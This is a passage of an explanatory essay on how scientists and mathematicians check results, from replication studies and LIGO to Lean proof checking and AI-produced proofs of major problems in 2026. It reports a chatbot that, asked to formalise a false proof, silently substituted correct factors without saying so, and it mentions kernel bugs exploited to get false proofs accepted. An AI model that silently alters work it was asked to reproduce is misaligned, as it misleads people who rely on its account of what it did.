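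Some evidence does link failed replications to context. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues had raters judge how much each of the 100 original findings was likely to depend on time, place or culture, and reported in 2016 that the findings rated more sensitive to context replicated less often. Yoel Inbar replied that social psychology has more of these findings than cognitive psychology and also replicates less often, and that the relationship largely disappeared within each field. None of these projects can rule out a difference that nobody has thought of. But original authors and other experts had the chance to name the differences they considered important, and correcting for those rarely restored the effect.

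### Getting it to work

Most scientists who repeat a result are not trying to settle a dispute. For *Self-correction in science*, Peterson and Panofsky (2021) interviewed 60 of the researchers who help the journal *Science* decide which submissions to send to referees. They distinguish two kinds of replication. In *diagnostic* replication, scientists test whether a claim is true, so they try to follow the original method and accept whatever result they get. In *integrative* replication, scientists repeat a result because they want to use it, so they will change the method to get the original outcome, for instance by replacing a chemical that has run out.

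The researchers they interviewed seldom did the first kind of replication and often did the second. How much an integrative replication reveals depends on the field. A physicist who studies solids said that if one group could do something, another should manage it within six months, because everyone has the same techniques. In fields like his, a group whose result nobody can repeat will look incompetent or dishonest. One physicist cited Jan Hendrik Schön's case as proof that the system works, arguing that no fraud could survive with the whole world trying to reproduce his results. The case is weaker evidence than he suggested, because outsiders mostly blamed themselves until someone noticed duplicated curves.

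Biologists were more reluctant to draw conclusions from a failure. An immunologist said a failure might only mean that his own postdoc wasn't good enough. An endocrinologist said that about half the findings his laboratory tried to build on didn't work well enough to pursue, even though it sometimes tried six or seven times. He guessed that with every effort, only 10 or 20% of the findings would prove impossible to reproduce. By his figures, he would drop 50 out of 100 findings, and 30 to 40 of those 50 would be reproducible, so he would usually be wrong to call a dropped finding false. He never did, because he was only deciding what his laboratory should work on.

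This is sensible for one laboratory, but it leaves everyone else badly informed, as the unreported failures to repeat Schön's work did. Peterson and Panofsky note that scientists sometimes use the experimenter's regress to keep believing in a result after failures, supposing that it would work with enough effort. Their interviewees were mostly senior people at wealthy institutions, who may be more comfortable with the present system than others. To do better in her replication, Vohs had to say in advance what a fair test would be and then persuade 36 laboratories to run it.

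### A detection that nobody else could repeat

On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, registered a gravitational wave. One detector is in Louisiana and the other is about 3,000 kilometres away in Washington state. Each sends laser light down two arms four kilometres long and compares their lengths. For a fifth of a second the difference in length between the arms changed by a few thousandths of the width of a proton. The pattern matched what general relativity predicts when two black holes spiral together and merge.

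No other group could repeat LIGO's measurement, because the merger had happened once, more than a billion years ago, and no other running detector was sensitive enough to record it. The European detector Virgo, in Italy, was being upgraded. LIGO's scientists therefore had to do most of the checking themselves, and they knew that other groups had failed to replicate Weber's claimed detections of gravitational waves.

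The two detectors provided the first check. The signal reached Louisiana 7 milliseconds before Washington, and a wave travelling at the speed of light would take at most 10 milliseconds to pass between them. To find out how often noise would produce such a match, the team shifted one detector's data in time against the other's, as Weber had. They repeated this millions of times with 16 days of data, simulating about 600,000 years of accidental coincidences, and found none as strong as the signal. After allowing for the number of searches they had made, they estimated that noise would produce one like it less than once in 203,000 years.

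LIGO had also spent years testing its own people. A few members had permission to secretly plant false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. In September 2010 they planted a convincing one. The rest of the collaboration analysed it for six months and wrote a paper announcing a discovery before the organizers revealed, in March 2011, that it was a test. In an earlier exercise the analysts had noticed a planted signal but decided it was too weak to claim. These tests checked the analysts' judgement as well as the equipment, and they discouraged anyone from adjusting the analysis to get a discovery, because the signal might be fake. When the real signal came, many members assumed it was another test. The leaders confirmed that nobody had planted it, and investigators found no sign of tampering.

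Collins's objection to calibration applies to LIGO too, because moving a mirror is still a substitute for a gravitational wave. But the objection is much weaker here, because by 2015 physicists had a detailed theory of what a wave would do to the mirrors and could compare the whole shape of the signal with the theory's predictions.

Separate teams inside the collaboration analysed the data in different ways. One program looked for any brief disturbance that appeared in both detectors, whatever its shape, and flagged the signal within three minutes. Others compared the data with about 250,000 predicted patterns. All of them found the event, but the checks were only partly independent because they used the same data. LIGO published the data, and in 2017 a group in Copenhagen reported that the noise in the two detectors seemed to be correlated, which would have undermined the calculation of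 how rare the signal was. Other physicists reanalysed the data and found no significant correlation.

LIGO recorded a second clear merger in December 2015, and the collaboration and its partners have since listed more than 200 likely events. More events make it less likely that the first was a fluke, but most come from the same instruments. A more independent check came on 17 August 2017, when the LIGO detectors registered two neutron stars merging. Less than two seconds after the merger, a NASA satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Virgo was running by then, and the three detectors together narrowed the source to a small patch of sky. Within eleven hours, astronomers searching that patch with telescopes found a new point of light in a galaxy 130 million light years away.

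## How do mathematicians come to accept proofs that few have read?

The evidence for a theorem is its proof, a chain of steps that each follow from earlier steps or from *axioms*, the assumptions that mathematicians start from. The whole proof is on the page, so any reader with enough training and patience can check it without special equipment or thousands of participants.

Few people read a given proof. Referees for mathematics journals are supposed to follow the whole argument, which can take years, and some specialties have fewer than a dozen researchers, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Most other readers want to use the theorem, so they skip the proof.

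A published proof also leaves out most of its steps. Deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms takes more than 26,000 steps, so mathematicians write "clearly" or "without loss of generality" and expect readers to fill in the rest. Each omission can hide a mistake. Suppose a proof of 129 pages has ten steps on each page, and each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that all 1,290 steps are right is about 28%.

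Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, is about 129 pages long. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. The version Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, and he needed his former student Richard Taylor's help to repair it, as Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. A referee, Nick Katz, had exposed the error by asking about a passage he couldn't follow. Mathematicians can often repair a faulty proof, which is one reason they tolerate the risk of accepting one.

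### Proofs as messages

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof on its own does little to make anyone believe a theorem. In their account, a mathematician first explains a proof to a colleague at a blackboard, and writes it up if the colleague finds it believable. Readers of the published version restate it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalize the theorem and use it in their own work. After enough of this, mathematicians regard the theorem as established.

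Proving a theorem in several ways is a good check, because an error in one proof is unlikely to recur in another that uses different ideas. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and other mathematicians have brought the total to more than 50.

De Millo and his co-authors also gave examples of proofs that were not enough to establish a result. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it 11 years later. More recently, an American and a Japanese team had announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third team then produced a proof that agreed with the American one, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider.

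The paper criticized a movement to prove computer programs correct by formal logic. A formal proof about even a small program can fill dozens of pages with trivial steps. Nobody would explain one to a colleague or borrow an idea from it, so people could never come to believe it the way they come to believe a theorem. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people would have to either accept such proofs on blind faith or reject them.

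W. D. Maurer replied the same year that people trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces from a programmer's text, and that they could trust a program that checks proofs in the same way. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan revived his reply in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), after researchers had formally verified a compiler and parts of operating systems, which the 1979 paper had considered hopeless. Leslie Lamport, another early critic, complained in his notes on *Letter to the Editor* that the 1979 paper had attacked a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

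Maurer's reply works if the purpose of reading a proof is to find wrong steps, because a machine can do that without interest or insight. But people also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true and what else might follow from it, and a machine check doesn't help with that.

### Too long to referee

In mathematics, a *group* is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a square. The finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof of the theorem that lists them all fills more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles by about 100 authors, according to Asperti and colleagues.

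Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. One part of it relied on a long unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason, which turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. During those 21 years, other mathematicians used the theorem, and no result they derived from it was found to be false. This shows a weakness in the idea that using a theorem tests its proof, since the consequences of a true theorem are true even if its proof is incomplete.

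The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who could not check all the calculations. After four years they said they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, as recounted in Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The journal published a short version in 2005 and put the code online without reviewing it.

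Hales had already decided to have the proof checked by *proof assistants*, programs in which people write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Translating a proof into this form is called *formalization*. Hales announced the project in January 2003, and he and a large team of collaborators finished it in August 2014, confirming that the referees' confidence had been justified.

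### A published proof that most experts reject

The *abc* conjecture is about whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that c is much larger than the product in only finitely many cases.

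In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof of more than 500 pages. It used a theory he had developed largely alone, and few people could understand it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, visited him for a week and concluded that a crucial step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory. In April 2020 two of his colleagues announced that a journal published by his own institute had accepted the proof. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although the journal said he had taken no part in the decision.

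The journal's acceptance of the proof changed few minds. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported in August 2026 that most experts still regard the conjecture as open and that hardly any will discuss the matter. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organizing a research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring together people from the wider field.

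Woit writes that Ivan Fesenko, a prominent supporter of the proof, dismissed the sceptics as incompetent. The argument then resembles the experimenter's regress, because if accepting the proof is the test of whether someone understands the theory, anyone who rejects the proof will be judged not to understand it.

The conjecture is short enough to state precisely, so if a proof assistant accepted a proof of it, experts could believe the result without mastering Mochizuki's theory. A June 2026 presentation by the developers of the proof assistant Lean lists his theory among the formalization projects under way (Lean (2026)). A failed attempt to formalize the proof would settle less, because supporters could say that the people formalizing it had misunderstood it.

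### The word of the elders

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, thinks that mathematicians rely too much on authority even when a proof is not in dispute. He complained to Vice in 2019 that if a respected senior mathematician uses a paper, others assume it is right. A mathematician may cite 20 papers in a new proof, including one with 1,000 pages of dense reasoning, without having checked any of them. Some important papers cite unpublished work. Buzzard believed that nobody, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematicians accepted it because "the elders have decreed that the proof is OK".

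Hardwig described the same dependence among physicists, but it is more surprising in mathematics, where the evidence is available to everyone. Buzzard thought there was a small but real chance that some of the field's "great castles are built on sand".

In September 2026 Buzzard confirmed that Lean had accepted a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced by an AI system. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his formalization project's blog, that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about the theorem from this, since he had already been 99.9% sure of it. But Wiles's proof is among the most closely studied of the last century, so this case is little evidence about the obscure 1,000-page papers that worried Buzzard. He still expects formalization to expose incomplete arguments in his own area.

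Scholze had shared some of Buzzard's worry. He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018, and spent much of 2019 on a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen hoped would give parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuous change, a new foundation in algebra. He believed he had a proof but still had "some small lingering doubts", and hardly anyone else knew the subject well enough to check it. In December 2020 he publicly asked for volunteers to formalize the proof in Lean.

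A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that Scholze was least sure of in about six months, and the whole theorem by July 2022, with only minor corrections. Kevin Hartnett's recent book about Lean tells the stories of both projects. A review on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that Hales wanted to convince the world, whereas Scholze wanted to convince himself. Mathematicians might well have accepted the theorem without a check because of Scholze's reputation.

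### Inside a proof assistant

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, builds mathematics up from definitions. It defines the natural numbers with two rules: zero is a natural number, and every natural number has a successor, the next number up. So 1 is the successor of 0, and 2 is the successor of 1. Addition also has two rules: n + 0 = n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m.

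A complete theorem and its proof can fit on one line:

```
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. To check it, Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the program that decides whether a proof follows the rules, has to find out whether the two sides are the same. Since 1 is the successor of 0, the second rule of addition turns 1 + 1 into the successor of 1 + 0. The first rule turns 1 + 0 into 1, so the left side is the successor of 1, which is 2. The sides match, and the kernel accepts the proof. If the line said 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would reject it. (For speed, the real kernel can take a shortcut when it adds specific numbers.)

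A claim about every number, such as 0 + n = n, needs more than calculation. The first rule gives n + 0 = n, but a proof in Lean can't use the fact that the order doesn't matter until someone has proved it.

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

This proof works by *induction*. Its third line covers the case where n is 0, which is true by the first rule. In the last line, we assume that 0 + k = k for some number k and prove the claim for the next number. If two things are equal, their successors are equal, so the successor of 0 + k is the successor of k. By the second rule, the successor of 0 + k is also 0 plus the successor of k, so 0 plus the successor of k equals the successor of k. The claim is therefore true for 0, so for 1, so for 2, and so on.

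The kernel checks only a translation of these lines, produced by a much larger part of Lean called the *elaborator*. The translation is in a plain, very detailed language in which a statement is a *type*. Programmers use types such as "whole number" or "text" to say what kind of thing a piece of data is. In Lean, a proof is a thing whose type is the statement it proves, so the kernel works out the proof's type and checks that it matches the statement. The elaborator and the commands that help people find proofs can contain mistakes, but the kernel should reject any bad proof they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that the kernel is small so that users have to trust less code.

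Users also have to trust the axioms. Lean has three built-in ones, including a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. Anyone can add more, and a single false axiom makes it possible to prove anything. Lean can't check whether an added axiom is consistent with the others, but it lists the axioms each proof uses so that people can inspect them, as the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains. A missing step in a proof also appears in this list, because Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom.

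The main obstacle to formalizing proofs has been the labour. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that formalizing one page of a textbook takes days or weeks, even if all the definitions are already in Lean. Volunteers have therefore built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly two million lines of definitions and proofs, including most of what mathematics undergraduates learn.

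Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean detected no gaps in Kumar's proof, but the proof exploited a kernel error that made it possible to prove any statement, true or false. By the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they fixed the error an hour after it was reported. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more kernel errors that they fixed in a release that September.

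A second checker, written by other people in another programming language, guards against such errors. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, did not share the bug that Kumar had used, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Two checkers with unrelated bugs are very unlikely to accept the same honest mistake, but they protect much less well against someone who knows about both bugs and is trying to get a false proof accepted. The people who checked an AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 used several checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

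### What the kernel cannot settle

In *A better Lean checker*, Jason Rute (2025) describes getting Lean to accept that 1 + 0 = 0 by first redefining the plus sign to mean multiplication. The kernel was right to accept this, because 1 × 0 is 0, and Lean's usual checks found nothing wrong. A tool called comparator can catch this trick. The user writes a trusted version of the statement in a separate file, and comparator tests whether the proof establishes exactly that statement. But a person still has to check that the statement in the file means what they intended.

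People can get this wrong by accident. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who forgets this may write a formula that looks like the one in a textbook but means something else. A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. In a complicated theorem, this problem may be hard to notice.

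*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford, argues that checking a statement still takes far less work than checking a proof. This is clearly true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. It is less true of Scholze's theorem, whose statement depends on a long series of unusual definitions. If one of them were wrong, Commelin's team could have proved a different theorem. The team therefore also proved familiar facts about its definitions to show they behaved as mathematicians would expect, much as physicists test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum they already know.

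De Millo and his co-authors had raised this problem in 1979, pointing out that what people want from a program is informal, so the step from that to a formal statement must be informal too. Maurer agreed, writing that a proof of correctness needs both a formal and an informal step, and that neither is valid without the other. The two sides were closer on this point than the tone of their dispute suggests.

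The kernel also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a million correct sums just as it accepts the Kepler conjecture. Mathematicians judge what matters by whether a result explains others or helps solve problems people care about, and much of the 1979 paper describes this process.

Acceptance by the kernel also doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof. According to Lean's developers, Commelin's team verified and even simplified Scholze's argument without fully understanding it. They could divide the work because each of them could see in Lean exactly what remained to be proved. Answering their questions forced Scholze to examine parts of the argument more closely than he ever had. In June 2021, after the team had verified the hardest part, he wrote that he finally understood why his own proof worked.

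## Who checks a proof produced by an AI system?

Mathematicians checked few new proofs with proof assistants when they had to formalize them by hand. In 2026 AI systems took over most of that work. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Months later, an AI system formalized it in 11 days. By September AI companies were announcing new theorems with Lean proofs attached.

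A kernel can check every step of such a proof. People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem they care about, and whether the accompanying paper makes the same argument as the formal proof. In four cases from autumn 2026, different people did different parts of this work, and some parts were still unfinished at the end of the year.

### A proof and its translation

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which it chose in 2000. One is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach an infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and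 verify it.

The first public argument was about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had heard about his work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and adopted their method (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI denied it. Few people doubted the logic, because Lean users ran the proof's hundreds of thousands of lines of code through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed.

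OpenAI had also published a paper in English and described the Lean code as a formalization of its results. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) that this doesn't show the paper is correct, although readers could easily conclude that it does.

The simplest example from Hansen's team is a school exercise: prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The team gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the argument the chatbot was asked to translate is still wrong.

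Something similar happened on a larger scale with the fluid equations. One lemma in OpenAI's paper is about recovering a function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. Write F for the rate of change and N⁻¹F for the recovered function. The paper claims that

size of N⁻¹F, counting m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F, counting m + 4 derivatives

The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F. Both the paper's proof and the Lean proof break the function into waves and add up bounds on their contributions. In the paper, the bound for a wave of frequency k shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, so it needs one more derivative. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite total, so nothing here suggests that the paper's estimate is false. But the Lean theorem is weaker, so readers can't use it to check whether the paper's lemma is right.

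Hansen's team found a bigger mismatch in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where the Lean code has a different formula from the written proof and reaches it by a different argument. They did not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but no machine has checked the written proof, so it needs referees like any other.

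Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### What happened to 722 manuscripts

On the day Hansen's paper appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups. A group can hold several proofs of one result, or a result and its consequences. Techno-Science (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

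A psychologist who tested 4,000 hypotheses and published only the successes would publish many false findings, because some tests succeed by chance. A valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed, but readers benefit from this only if there is a reliable way to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. If 3,600 of 4,000 attempted proofs failed and screening wrongly passed 1% of those, the release would contain 36 false results. The proof checker Lean can remove nearly all of these where a formal proof exists, but only about 42% of the main results had one. Readers had to check the other 58% for mistakes.

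On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, which were related. It revised another 14 to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Retraction Watch, which Mint cites. In total, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within a day. Errors found that quickly are presumably the easy ones to find, so this figure should not be treated as the error rate.

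Some later reports give 719 manuscripts instead of 722 because of the withdrawals. In November the newsletter Understanding AI gave the number as 706 without explanation. The lower number could reflect further withdrawals or another way of counting. Where reports give a figure in the 370s, it refers to groups of results rather than manuscripts.

OpenAI had an outside group to consult, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group's guidelines called for prompt release through the usual academic channels, with the name of the model, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI said it had followed them. It published the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that it left out the prompts and the computing time for individual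 problems. OpenAI also put the papers in its own online repository.

Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the prompt that produced it. The prompt matters for a different claim, which OpenAI made to *Scientific American*, that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Nobody outside the company can test this claim about what the model can do. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat it as unverified "until and unless they release the model and people can replicate their results". Whether it is true matters to mathematicians deciding whether to spend a year on a problem that a model might solve in an afternoon.

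### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize Problem on this theory asks mathematicians to show that it exists, meaning that someone can construct it exactly and without contradictions, and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

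OpenAI says its model produced the Yang–Mills existence proof on 9 September and that the company finished formalizing it on 16 October. This time OpenAI withheld the proof from publication and gave the 1,147-page text to five physicists led by David Gross, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it. AGMAI called for immediate release, and mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that this kind of secrecy lets needless errors survive.

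The five physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Lean had checked the steps, and the physicists had checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the formalization, but nobody had vouched for the written proof. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, as Mint reported, and they held it back for another two weeks or so.

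Peter Woit, who had also followed the *abc* dispute, thinks they accepted the wrong statement. His *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless other techniques establish the properties of the result. In a compactness argument, a mathematician builds a series of approximations, for instance on finer and finer grids, and shows that some of them must approach a limit. The argument doesn't show what the limit is like. It could be a theory in which particles never affect one another, which would not be Yang–Mills theory. Woit says OpenAI proved this weak kind of existence and nothing comparable to a mass gap.

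Woit is a hostile critic who calls the text "slop" and the announcement a publicity stunt, but his objection rests on the prize's own wording. On the other side, Jaffe was one of the five physicists, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". More proof checkers would not help resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what had to be proved.

The physicists released the 1,147 pages in late November, after what they called a good deal of controversy. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they defended the delay by saying they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so the delay mainly kept critics from examining the argument. It was also not very effective, since by Woit's account other groups began using AI agents to write their own explanations within hours of the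 Lean code's release.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. This conjecture, called the *Riemann hypothesis*, determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

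On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he credited jointly to himself and Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The announcement was a note of four pages on his personal website. He had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which he admits that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

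The author published a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files instead of a readable proof. Authors normally vouch for a proof by being able to explain it, and referees test that explanation. Here the author could not explain the whole proof, and no referee could have read it.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published on his Xena blog four questions to ask about any proof supposedly checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as criteria in a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted in full.

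They first checked whether the formal statement was correct. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Alpöge used a definition that other people had already written for Mathlib. It states that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. (Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every point, so the definition excludes 1.) Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind it, which also used these definitions to prove a classic theorem about primes. That is some evidence that the definitions are correct. Specialists in Lean and number theory had also reviewed the statement long before anyone had a proof to promote.

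Next, the library has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same file when they exported the raw proof. The library's only direct dependency was Mathlib, so nobody had to inspect other people's code for hidden assumptions.

The third question was whether Alpöge had proved that statement or a different one. The community put the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib, and checks with two separate tools, comparator and con-leche, showed that it exactly matched his theorem.

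Buzzard's last question was whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. The concern was realistic, since Kumar had found errors in two checkers that summer. In September the security company Trail of Bits also used a flaw outside the kernel to make Lean display a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The false proof could be detected because its list of axioms included an extra one (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). Alpöge's proof used only the three standard axioms. The exported file passed Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, some written by outsiders and in other programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. The checkers read only the exported file, so malicious code in the original library could not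 have interfered with them.

Sutherland published a log of his own checks at MIT, which Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarizes. He compiled all 175,187 files. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded a step limit, then accepted them after he raised it. He also used the proof to derive another statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which gives a little more assurance that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. He put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

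The checkers are independent only in how they test the proof's steps. They all use the same definitions, so if Mathlib had defined zeta wrongly, every checker would have accepted the wrong theorem. The people who had reviewed the definitions protected against this, which is why the first of the four criteria matters so much. Understanding AI was therefore only nearly right when it wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The two organizations that coordinate work on Lean and Mathlib endorsed one joint statement, although some newspapers reported that two independent organizations had verified the proof.

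The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's log also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe primes that share a remainder, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, which all leave 3 when divided by 4. Conjectures about wider families of functions remain open.

The Lean communities worked through 17 million lines in a day, which was unusually fast. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 900-page attempt at the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo said that it still had gaps. He had shown it to other mathematicians months before, and they were still working through it in late November.

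### Is a certificate enough?

The Clay Institute awards its prizes only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it, so a certificate is not enough. On 22 November its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). In early December the institute had not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1*, 2026).

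The two-year wait gives people time to find mistakes in an argument that only a few can follow. It now adds very little to checking the logic of a formal proof. It could still help in a case like Yang–Mills, where specialists disagree about the statement. It also gives mathematicians time to work out what a proof contains.

People who only want to use a theorem can reasonably rely on the certificate. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization. For example, a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalized hypothesis held for Dirichlet L-functions. Someone who uses the test doesn't need to understand Alpöge's proof, just as a chemist can use a catalyst without understanding how its inventor found it. Mathematicians were already using theorems whose proofs they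 had not read, and this one has been checked far more strictly than most of those.

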